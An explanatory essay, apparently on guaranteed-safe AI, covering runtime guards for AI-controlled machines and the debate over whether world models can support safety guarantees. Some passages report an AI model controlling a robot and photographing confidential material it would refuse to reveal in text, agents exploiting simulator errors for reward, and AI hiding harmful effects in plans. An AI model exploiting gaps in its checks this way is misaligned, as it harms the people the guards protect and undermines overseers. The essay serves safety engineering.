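A guard that refused every request would also be safe, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the guard never intervenes. If the agent proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the backup controller finds a recovery plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every good plan, then the machine always does what the agent asks.

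Their most striking test uses simulated F-16 fighters that all fly towards the centre of a circle. For the backup controller, they deliberately chose untrustworthy neural networks, compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. When black-box Simplex enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. Because the guard lets aircraft come almost as close as the rule allows, the required separation has to include a margin for errors in the model.

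### Shielding

Shielding comes from computer science and works on a finite set of states and actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys its use with reinforcement learning, where an agent may try dangerous actions. A program treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. It computes in advance every action that would let the environment force a safety violation, immediately or later, and the shield removes those actions from the agent's choices.

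A coarse version of the trolley is small enough to solve by hand. Measure the gap in whole cells and let the speed be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the trolley changes its speed by at most one and then moves that many cells. A gap of zero means a collision, and the person stands still. The program removes losing states in rounds:

- In the first round, it removes states from which even braking leads straight to a collision. These are speed 3 with a gap of 1 or 2, and speed 2 with a gap of 1.
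- In the second round, it removes states from which every action leads to a collision or to a state that has already gone. Speed 3 with a gap of 3 goes, because braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1.
- In the third round, it finds nothing more to remove, so it stops.

Suppose the trolley is at speed 2 with a gap of 4. Speeding up would lead to speed 3 with a gap of 1, a losing state, so the shield blocks it. Holding speed would lead to speed 2 with a gap of 2, which is still on the list, so the shield allows it. Every state left on the list has at least one action that leads to a state on the list, so by induction an agent restricted to those actions can never run out of safe moves. If the person could move too, the program would keep a state only if some action led to a state on the list no matter how the person moved.

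The shield blocks only the actions it must, and nobody needs to design a backup manoeuvre, because the program finds whatever escapes exist. Specifications can also include timing rules, such as requiring one signal to follow another within five steps. Designers can place the shield before the agent, so that the agent chooses only from safe actions, or after it, to replace unsafe choices.

The list can get very long. With 100 possible gaps and 20 speeds, the trolley has 2,000 states, but with five people at separate distances it has 20 × 100⁵, or 200 billion. Könighofer and colleagues describe a variant that analyses only the next few steps, between the agent's decisions, but it has no guaranteed finishing time, so it suits agents that can wait. Another variant, the probabilistic shield, blocks an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is below a threshold. All of these methods assume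 that the finite model captures everything relevant to safety. For a physical machine, somebody has to round continuous positions and speeds to a grid without hiding a possible collision.

### The smallest change to a command

The guards so far approve an action or replace it. A control barrier function filter adjusts it instead. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the machine has some safety margin left and zero at the edge of the safe set. Whenever the agent proposes a command, the filter solves this problem, in which u is the command that the machine will carry out:

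minimise ‖u − u_agent‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h), with u within the limits of the motors and brakes

The first line selects the command closest to the agent's. The second limits how fast the margin may shrink. Because α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, the limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. In many machines dh/dt changes linearly with the command, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which computers can solve very quickly.

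For the trolley, a suitable margin is the gap minus the braking distance, h = g − v²/4. If u is the acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/2. With α(h) = 5h and time in seconds, the condition at 2 m/s becomes u ≤ 5h − 2. When the gap is 1.4 m, h is 0.4, so u can be at most zero, and the filter replaces the agent's +1 m/s² with zero acceleration. When the gap is 1.3 m, u can be at most −0.5, so the trolley brakes gently. The filter requires the full −2 m/s² only at h = 0. It intervenes earlier than the Simplex guard and brakes more gently. With α(h) = 10h, it would have allowed the acceleration at 1.4 m and braked harder later.

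The safety argument is a continuous form of induction. With α(h) = 5h, the margin loses at most about 39 per cent of its value in any tenth of a second. If it is positive at the start of that interval, it is still positive at the end, so it never reaches zero in finite time.

This argument needs a good h, and the obvious choice can be useless. Suppose the designer uses the gap itself as h. Then dh/dt is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration. At 2 m/s the trolley needs 1 m to stop, but the filter's condition holds until the gap is down to 0.4 m, and from then on no command can satisfy it. With a valid h, some command within the machine's limits always satisfies the condition. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* notes that such functions are hard to find when there are several constraints and the motors have limited power.

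One way to construct h is with a backup controller. Kim and colleagues describe a filter that simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest margin along the way as h. For a trolley that brakes fully, this equals the gap minus the braking distance. The computer checks the condition at a limited number of points along the manoeuvre. On real hardware, barrier functions have a mixed record. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* describes 16 outdoor flights by a camera-guided drone with a barrier-function filter, and the drone failed to maintain safety in 4 of them.

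### The gatekeeper algorithm

*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) presents an algorithm for machines that discover their surroundings as they move. Like black-box Simplex, it keeps a trajectory in reserve that ends in a safe state, but it also searches for the latest moment at which the backup controller could take over. It first simulates following the planner's whole path and switching to the backup at the end. If that fails, it tries progressively earlier switches and commits to the first trajectory that passes. With ten candidates, a typical search took 3.4 milliseconds.

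Kim and colleagues show in simulation why the search matters. A robot has to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter is a pocket in the wall. A simpler guard, which checks only whether the robot could retreat after one more step, kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached the goal. The gatekeeper algorithm let the robot hide once and then leave, because it found that the robot could still reach safety by switching to the backup controller later. With gatekeeper, the robot's own controller was in charge 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent with the simpler guard.

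The proof is the same induction, with a committed trajectory in place of a stored plan. It assumes that any region the sensors report as safe is safe, and that later readings never reclassify it as unsafe. Wind and other disturbances must stay below a known limit, as must the machine's deviation from its trajectory. A backup controller must also be able to keep the machine within some set of safe states. Agrawal and colleagues also require extra clearance at the end of each trajectory, because without it the machine could get stuck in a safe position from which no new trajectory would ever pass the check.

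They first tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter that traces the edge of a wildfire. Its only information about the fire is an image of the nearest part every ten seconds and a maximum spread rate of 8 km/h. The backup manoeuvre is to fly directly away from the flames. In a 50-minute flight, the unguarded planner strayed as far as 32 m into the fire. An older safety planner kept the helicopter out of the flames but let them surround it. With gatekeeper, the helicopter stayed at least 49 m from the fire and averaged 14.9 m/s, close to the target of 15 m/s. With a more cautious world model, which doubled the assumed maximum spread rate to 16 km/h, the average speed fell to 12.1 m/s.

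They then flew a real 820 g drone through obstacles that it mapped with a depth camera as it went. The planner chose a route through a 0.45 m gap. The drone is 0.3 m wide, but with allowances for map resolution and for position and tracking errors, the guard required 0.58 m. It rejected the route, and the drone stopped and turned to scan its surroundings. The guard then marked the rejected route with a virtual obstacle so that the planner would try another. It did this nine times before the drone reached its goal.

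The flight shows that the algorithm can run on a small onboard computer with real sensors. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the drone met the assumptions only approximately. The team set the margin for tracking error at 0.1 m because they had measured errors of 5 to 10 cm in earlier flights, but the proof assumes a limit that the error never exceeds. The guard also predicted the drone's motion with a simplified model, because communication delays between the onboard computer and the flight controller had made a fuller model perform worse. The test had no moving obstacles, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that if the guard had to assume them, the region it could certify as safe might quickly shrink to nothing.

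### A guard in service on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has carried a guard of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since autumn 2014. The pilot plays the role of the unverified controller. When the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident, also recorded in a declassified video, in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times. The system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

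This recovery shows that an air force was willing to let a small guard overrule its pilots, and that the guard worked when the main controller had failed completely. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the system acts too late or without need. The problem also suits the method unusually well. The system guards against one hazard and doesn't need a neural network to recognise anything, the ground doesn't move, and the same manoeuvre is right in nearly every case.

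### Guards that have to recognise things

A self-driving car's guard can check a proposed turn with a few lines of arithmetic, but it needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from machine-learned perception. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard can approve a turn that hits her. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this reliance on perception as the central difficulty for their approach.

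The first recommendation is to avoid the need for learned perception where possible. An AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a block of airspace needs only conventional navigation equipment to check its position and a conventional autopilot to turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't have to interpret traffic.

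On an ordinary road, the nearest equivalent is an automatic emergency brake built from conventional sensors and software, but it protects against too few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which these systems on current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Adding more functions of this kind would cover more hazards but also cause more false alarms and abrupt stops.

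They therefore suggest layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second steps in if the plant drifts towards its limits, and a shutdown system is the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the second system makes it less likely that the shutdown system will be needed. In a car, the middle layer could use learned perception of its own, with the conventional emergency brake as the last layer.

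The middle layer can make failures much rarer by reducing how often the machine needs its last-resort system. Suppose that system fails once in every 10,000 uses. If the machine uses it once an hour, it will fail about every 14 months of operation. If the other layers reduce this to once a year, it will fail about once in 10,000 years. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller for the same reason, since a guard that is needed less often will fail less often.

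The middle layer can't do this if it shares the agent's picture of the world, because both will then miss the same pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby consider giving it separate sensors, or separate software to interpret the same ones. They also consider giving it a simpler picture, with a generous box around every object and no attempt to identify the object. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 suggests why the simpler picture might help. The car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that only needed to detect an object would not have depended on that classification.

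Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet prove that such a picture is accurate. They also don't expect two perception systems to fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They advise using learned guards to reduce the load on the last layer, and basing the safety claim on a last layer that engineers can verify by conventional means.

### Processes without a safe stop

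In every version of the argument, the backup controller brings the machine to a state it can hold: a standstill for the trolley, hovering for the drone. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so *Online Safety Verification of Trajectories for Unmanned Flight* uses circles in which an aerial robot can loiter. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a similar approach for a fast-moving swarm.

Even these states don't last. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their drone stays safe indefinitely, but they leave out its battery, which lets it hover for only 15 minutes. An aeroplane flying in circles eventually runs out of fuel. The backup controller gives someone else time to take over, as the instructor was trying to get the student pilot to do. Mehmood and colleagues describe the circling as a way to allow for human intervention.

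Many processes allow even less time. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators can't meet demand, and the grid's frequency starts to fall. Disconnecting equipment to protect it may worsen the shortage, and doing nothing may cause more generators to trip. Disconnecting customers relieves the shortage, but some of them may depend on electricity for medical devices. An AI system that adjusts the drug keeping a patient's blood pressure up presents a similar problem. If a guard stops the infusion, the pressure may collapse, and if it keeps the infusion at the last dose, that dose may be wrong within minutes. Even a nuclear shutdown can be a complex operation that needs expert operators, as Bloomfield and Rushby note with reference to Fukushima, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops.

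Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some systems and environments may have no suitable backup controller. Engineers can still design a backup that aims for the least harmful outcome, for example by disconnecting grid customers in a fixed order. The specification then has to rank harms, which is much harder than requiring a gap to stay above zero. The backup may also have to respond skilfully to an unforeseen disturbance, and a controller that can do that is unlikely to be small. Black-box Simplex would allow engineers to use such a controller without certifying it, but the guard would still have to predict the grid's or patient's behaviour accurately throughout the emergency and find a plan that ends in a safe state.

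## The case that no model of an open world can carry a guarantee

A static proof and a runtime guard both fail when the physical process does something the world model rules out. Sceptics think this is unavoidable in an open setting, where people, objects and events that nobody listed in advance can appear. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification means deducing guarantees from fully specified rules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a shorter case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for AI. Nora Ammann answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

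### Proofs about software and a landing on Mars

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's onboard software fail. Dickson points out that this proof did not cover short circuits, faulty transistors or the descent itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

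Dickson argues that a proof works on symbols, so it can only cover a symbolic description of the world. Developers of self-driving cars verify parts of their onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, and Dickson takes its absence as a sign that it isn't practical. Hatfield-Dodds says that adding a world model just moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

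Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but answers that a model can be true without being exact. For the five-state machine, for example, a limit of 0.2 on the chance of a step up covered every lower value. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps much that can't, is called a sound over-approximation. Whatever engineers prove safe in such a model is also safe in reality.

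This deals with part of the objection. Dickson describes proponents as wanting a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues ask for an upper limit on the probability of harm. But soundness is a claim about the world, and no proof can establish it. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, and the developers represented it with three extra springs. She says that was good enough to beat most people, and a table-tennis robot can misjudge some shots without serious consequences, but nobody has certified how large the error can be.

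Ammann also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would need a perfect account of what its authors don't know. Ammann proposes limiting the damage with a monitor that compares predictions with measurements and switches to a backup controller when they diverge.

The warehouse trolley shows what such a monitor can miss. The trolley is travelling at 2 m/s, and its world model puts its maximum braking at 2 m/s², but spilled oil has reduced the real figure to 1 m/s². As long as the trolley holds its speed, the predictions match the measurements exactly. The guard starts braking 1.2 m from a person because the model predicts a stopping distance of 1.0 m. The monitor can detect the error only once braking begins, when the brakes, which are also the backup, are already fully on. The trolley needs 2.0 m to stop, so it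 hits the person at about 1.3 m/s.

Engineers could make the trolley test its brakes every few seconds, but they would first have to anticipate slippery floors. Monitoring helps when the machine's measurements show an error early. It can't help with a hazard that gives no early warning, so Dietterich's objection holds for open settings, and the best reply is to use the gatekeeper only in closed ones.

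### Bounds in place of measurements

Even a correct model needs a starting state, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure one completely. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people, for example, would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

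This objection has a fairly good answer. If a guard's sensors put the gap between 1.3 and 1.5 m, it can assume 1.3 without knowing the position of every atom in the trolley. Ammann applies the same idea to the virus. She says that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a body.

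The bound in her example also leaves out some harms. A virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy crops. Dickson notes that a DNA sequence that doesn't encode a virus can also do harm if somebody inserts it into a human cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even the basic biology is missing, since researchers don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark's proposal for provably safe DNA synthesis machines started this dispute. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro says critics misread the proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is much more realistic to prove, and it leaves the biology to the board's judgement rather than the proof.

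### Bounds too wide to be useful

A cautious model may forbid everything. In another comment under the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. Ammann recognises the danger in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with her and her co-author Ben Goldhaber. She says she could easily write a model of toxicity that is always uncertain and therefore blocks every substance; such a model would be sound, but nobody would want it.

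The wider the bounds a guard assumes on people's speed and the trolley's braking, the more space it must keep clear. At 2 m/s with good brakes, the trolley needs 1 m to stop for a person who stands still. If the person might walk towards it at 1.5 m/s, the guard has to keep 2.5 m clear. If the guard must allow for someone sprinting at 8 m/s and for oil that cuts the braking to 0.5 m/s², stopping takes four seconds and 4 m. The person could cover 32 m in that time, so the guard needs 36 m, and in most warehouses the trolley would hardly ever move. At 0.5 m/s, it would need only 8.25 m. Engineers can often make up for a wide bound by slowing the machine, provided a machine that slow is still useful to someone.

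Ammann would choose domains where narrow bounds are plausible. Like Dalrymple, she wants good scientific understanding of the domain, and she also wants processes that are not chaotic and in which the behaviour of many people averages out, such as demand on an electricity grid. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. People and other systems still affect a grid at its boundary, and she would represent those effects as further uncertainty, which widens the bounds.

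Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. Ammann replies that narrow applications can add up, and that securing power and water supplies would make society less vulnerable to hostile people or AI systems.

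His complaint is a fair criticism of the larger programme, which has to show that the domains it can handle are the ones that matter, but it isn't a reason to reject a gatekeeper for a grid. Neither side can settle on principle whether useful bounds exist for a particular grid, because that depends on measurements of the grid.

### Writing down harm

A guarantee also needs a definition of what it excludes. Dickson observes that a proof about "harmful" DNA needs a complete account of harm, and that some harms don't have one. For example, a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, but a rule against false images would miss it.

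Goldhaber grants in the podcast that putting human values into formal terms is "really tricky", and he isn't sure whether world models or specifications will be harder. His example is the rule that a self-driving car must not cross a double yellow line. The rule is usually good, but the car should cross the line to avoid a person in the road. Designers can rank avoiding the person above staying in the lane, but they then need to decide what the car should do if a cyclist is coming the other way, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

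Ammann would use a narrower specification, which can define conditions to avoid without covering everything people want. A guard with a backup controller only has to check that the machine can still recover. AI tools could search for surprising cases that a draft specification permits.

These replies work where a simple physical quantity covers nearly all the harm. For a boiler, a pressure limit may be enough. In other cases, recoverability helps less than it seems to, because someone still has to say which states are safe to recover to. For example, a trolley that stops in front of a fire exit avoids a collision but may trap people in a burning building.

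### The right action in context

As in the fire exit example, harm may come from what a robot decides to do, but guards in robotics mostly check how it moves. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, reports that decades of work on safe robots deal almost entirely with narrow tasks where safety has a clear definition, such as not hitting anyone who enters a factory robot's workspace. Companies are now building robot foundation models, large general-purpose models that take an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and produce the movements to carry it out.

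The white paper describes an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which the language model Claude controlled a robot. Claude refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, but when somebody asked it to photograph confidential material with the robot's camera, it took the picture and handed it over. Doing so would not have triggered a collision guard.

Better sensors won't always close this gap. Suppose a care robot grips an elderly man's arm hard enough to leave a bruise. If he was about to fall, the robot was right, but if he was trying to leave the room, it was restraining him against his will. The force and movement may be identical in both cases, so a gatekeeper needs information about what would have happened without the grip and what the man wanted. Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing addresses the first, provided the world model can predict a fall. The second may depend on an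 agreement between the man and his carers that no sensor could detect.

A designer can avoid the problem by restricting the robot to tasks where context hardly matters, or by requiring a person to approve certain actions. But the appeal of these robots is that they can follow any ordinary instruction in any ordinary room. Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is too open, and a robot that takes orders in natural language brings that openness into the physical world. So far, the reply to this sceptical argument is weaker than the replies to the others. The Physical AI Safety Institute mentions early attempts to extend older robotics methods to more open-ended ideas of safety. It is also raising money for research on the problem, so it has an interest in describing the field as neglected, but the experiment with Claude is evidence regardless of that interest.

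### Help from AI, and whether to trust it

Proponents expect AI to make large world models practical to build. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but he sees little sign that it will help with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. Experts have already spent millions of hours on those problems. Artificial general intelligence, as he uses the term, would only match a human expert, so he doubts that adding more of it would change much before superintelligence arrives, which he says would be too late.

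Ammann cites a rise in AI success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, from 26 to 63 per cent within a year, but Dickson had already conceded the point about proofs. Her comparison with programming assistants is more relevant, since writing a model in a formal language is a lot like writing code. If a grid model is incomplete because nobody has had time to enter and cross-check the equipment records, a large supply of expert-level labour would help complete it, which weakens Dickson's argument. His argument is stronger for human biology, where experts lack knowledge and measurements, and extra labour would help less.

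Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, asks whether the agent and the world model might make the same mistakes, since both would come from AI systems trained on much the same material. Goldhaber agrees that some overlap is likely and relies on the world model being a separate, written document that people can audit. Auditors are good at catching a wrong number but much worse at catching a missing hazard, because there is nothing on the page to question. So the modelling assistant doesn't need to be trustworthy in everything, but its omissions are a real danger, and human readers may miss the same hazards.

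### The comparison with bridges and aircraft

Proponents often point out that society already relies on guarantees of this kind. In the podcast, Ammann gives the example of an engineer who can say that a bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing within ten years if nobody overloads it. That figure also comes from a model. Dickson replies that engineers treat such figures as estimates, and that most real failure rates come from records of past systems.

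Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to show that a certificate belongs to a particular system. These methods can identify the software but can't detect worn brakes, so Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continual inspection. Airlines already inspect aircraft throughout the aircraft's working lives. This part of the comparison helps the proponents, because it shows that a guarantee can be worth having even if people have to keep checking its premises.

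The comparison fails because the loads arise differently. Wind strikes a bridge regardless of where its weakest weld is, but an AI agent that searches for the best plan may find the places where the world model is wrong, even if it has no hostile intention.

Suppose 10,000 plans for moving goods through a warehouse pass the safety check, but the world model is wrong about ten of them. Those ten are the fastest, and they are dangerous, because they rely on braking harder than the trolley can. Choosing a plan at random would give a dangerous one 0.1 per cent of the time, but an agent that chooses the fastest plan gets a dangerous one every time. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for occasional model errors assumes a limit on how often the model is wrong. That limit has to hold for the situations the agent selects, so an error rate measured in ordinary operation could be far too low.

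Proponents have a good answer in theory. If the model is a sound over-approximation, no dangerous plan passes, however hard the agent searches. Omohundro argues in his comment that powerful AI systems make proofs more necessary, because they are likely to find whatever weaknesses testing has missed. But the answer assumes that the model is sound, and one false assumption in it could let the agent find a dangerous plan that passes.

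Ammann proposes another safeguard against an AI that hides harmful effects in its solutions. The gatekeeper could demand a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. In a warehouse, though, thousands of plans would meet the requirements. Designers could get a unique answer by asking for the fastest plan, but in the example above, even an honest AI would then choose a dangerous one.

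### False confidence

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says, in his comment under the reply, that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is a good criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the engineering, because a guarantee that depends on premises gives people a reason to monitor them. Ammann says the approach doesn't promise complete safety. A commenter who works on the approach sees it as one imperfect layer among several, and says this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name.

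The name matters because people act on it. A certificate might say that a warehouse trolley "will not hit a person who is standing still on a dry floor, if the brakes and sensors work". A manager who reads only that the trolley is "certified safe" may remove the barriers between the trolleys and the staff. The certificate would then have made the warehouse more dangerous, even though everything in it was true.

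A certified number can be misleading on its own. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in 10,000 if the world model is sound, and the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't. They can then claim only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1.01 per cent, the sum of the two, which is about a hundred times the certified figure. A proof that lowered the first figure to one in a million would still leave the total at 1.0001 per cent. If tests of the model against the real machine reduced the engineers' doubt to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to 0.11 per cent with the original proof.

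## How accurate a model of a physical system can be made

Engineers can reduce their uncertainty about a world model further for some physical processes than for others. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can reliably predict whether a tight-fitting peg will slide into its hole or jam. Most systems that need a gatekeeper involve both kinds of process.

### Where the errors come from

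The simplest error is a wrong number in a correct equation, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or a delay. Engineers fix such errors by system identification, in which they record the machine's behaviour and adjust the model until it reproduces the recording. This only works if the recording contains the behaviour that matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that grasps that never slip provide little information about sliding friction. Similarly, if a trolley has only ever braked at 0.5 m/s², its records fit a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² just as well as one of 2 m/s².

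A missing mechanism is worse, because no choice of numbers can make up for it. The monograph gives the example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots keep stalling, although the simulated robot opens the drawer easily. Engineers pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the model lacks. If they had just raised the simulated friction until the simulated robot stalled too, the model would have matched the drawer at one pulling speed and been wrong at others, because a damper resists fast pulls more than slow ones.

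A correct model can also become wrong. Brakes wear, and motors respond differently as they heat up. Other people also change the system, as when a maintenance crew opens a switch on the grid or a supervisor loads the trolley with twice the usual weight. Better physics doesn't help with these changes, so someone has to update the model before the gatekeeper next relies on it.

Human behaviour is harder to model because people react to the machine, as drivers may around autonomous cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and readable, because such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

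### How MuJoCo simplifies contact

Contact causes trouble even when nobody touches the equipment and nothing wears out. For a rigid cup on a rigid table, let g be the gap between them and f the force with which they push each other apart. Then:

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g × f = 0

A cup and the table it rests on can't overlap or pull on each other, and they push only where they touch. The last condition, called complementarity, makes the motion change abruptly when contact begins or ends. Friction adds another abrupt change, because an object stays still until the sideways force reaches a limit and then slides. These abrupt changes are hard to compute quickly, and they make it harder for a program to find good actions through small adjustments.

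According to the documentation for MuJoCo, its contact model drops strict complementarity and treats contact as slightly soft, so that each time step becomes a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly and reliably. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes two resulting errors: an object under load sinks into the surface, and the surface pushes on a sliding object that isn't quite touching it. The gap between the sliding object and the surface is roughly the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, it is 1 mm. The sinking is usually small too, but it reached tens of millimetres in one drop test of a simulated humanoid robot.

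An error of a millimetre makes no difference to the trolley, but it matters a great deal for a peg with a tenth of a millimetre of clearance in its hole. *Physical AI* warns that in tight insertion or stacking, a model with soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. A gatekeeper using this model would approve the insertion, and the robot would then push hard on the jammed part.

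Simulators can also let objects slip when friction should hold them. *GS-Playground* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated gripper must hold a cube for five seconds, with 10 per cent more friction than it should need. In MuJoCo the cube slipped. *CRISP* (2026) describes a block on a 30-degree slope with just enough friction to hold it, and in MuJoCo the block crept downhill. With less friction it should have slid along the slope, but it lifted off the surface. Both tests come from developers of rival simulators, who had an incentive to pick cases that MuJoCo handles badly. Still, *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) had already noted unphysical behaviour during slip, and it found that tuning MuJoCo's softness settings did not improve its predictions of real impacts.

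Errors that only made a gatekeeper too cautious would be tolerable, but MuJoCo's errors can also make it too permissive. A simulated gripper may drop a cube that a real one would hold, and a simulated peg may fit where a real one would jam. So MuJoCo with its usual settings is not a sound over-approximation of contact, and a proof about the simulated robot does not carry over to the real one.

Other engines have their own problems. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed recorded movements in which a robot passes a shuttlecock or a pen from one hand to the other. The handovers succeeded in MuJoCo, but in PhysX, another widely used engine, the objects rolled away before the robot could grasp them. Adjusting the damping fixed this.

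Comparisons with hardware have had mixed results. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot finger made the same three taps in MuJoCo and in reality. The contact forces differed by 5.3 newtons (root mean square), about the weight of half a kilogram, though the test covered only one finger and one sequence. By contrast, *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports that a MuJoCo model of a flexible, tendon-driven arm tracked the real arm's tip with a mean error of 4.1 per cent after system identification.

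That mean error is good enough for many purposes, but a gatekeeper needs an upper limit on the error. When the same team compared a finely divided version of the model with a more exact theory of bending rods, the mean error was 0.2 per cent of the arm's length, but the worst errors were about 1 per cent.

Training can make matters worse, because an agent may learn to get more reward by exploiting overlaps or spurious impulses. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful plans with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or slightly different contact settings, and discarding those that no longer work. A gatekeeper could apply the same check before approving a plan. The check would catch many numerical artefacts but not a damper missing from the model, because every replay would omit it too.

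### How small errors grow

A gatekeeper usually has to predict several steps ahead, and each prediction starts from the result of the last. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. If the starting state is exact, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After n steps the sum is:

error ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

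For L = 1 the limit is simply nε. With ε at 1 cm, small differences in L have large effects:

| L | Error limit after 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | 11.6 m |

L is below 1 when the system tends to return to the same path, as with a ball rolling in a bowl or a drone whose autopilot corrects its drift. It is above 1 when nearby paths separate, as with a pencil balanced on its point. When objects make contact, a single step can separate nearby paths completely. For example, a peg may enter a hole from one position but hit the rim if it starts very slightly to the side.

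When L is 1.1, improving the model enough to halve ε lets a long prediction run only about seven steps further before the error limit grows to the same size. Adding a feedback controller that brings L below 1 helps far more, because the limit then stops growing. These are worst-case figures, and in practice some errors cancel.

Gatekeepers can also avoid long predictions. A runtime guard starts again from a new measurement at each step, so it only has to predict to the end of the backup manoeuvre. For the trolley that is about a second, or ten steps of a tenth of a second, and even with L at 1.1 the prediction error is at most 16 cm. A static proof like the one for the five-state machine only has to check one step from each state. Both methods still need a correct limit on the error of a single step.

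### The trolley on a wet floor

The runtime guard in the earlier example approved a burst of acceleration when the trolley was 1.4 m from a person. Accelerating from 2 to 2.1 m/s and then stopping would take 1.31 m if the brakes could slow the trolley at 2 m/s². If the floor is wet and they can slow it at only 1.5 m/s², the trolley still covers 0.205 m while accelerating, but stopping takes 2.1²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m, for a total of 1.675 m. It hits the person at about 0.9 m/s. The guard's logic and arithmetic were correct, and the agent did only what the guard allowed, but the braking figure in the guard's model was wrong for a wet floor.

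The guard could instead assume that the brakes may be weaker than their rating. The distance it requires before allowing the same acceleration then rises quickly:

| Weakest braking assumed | Clear distance required |
|---|---|
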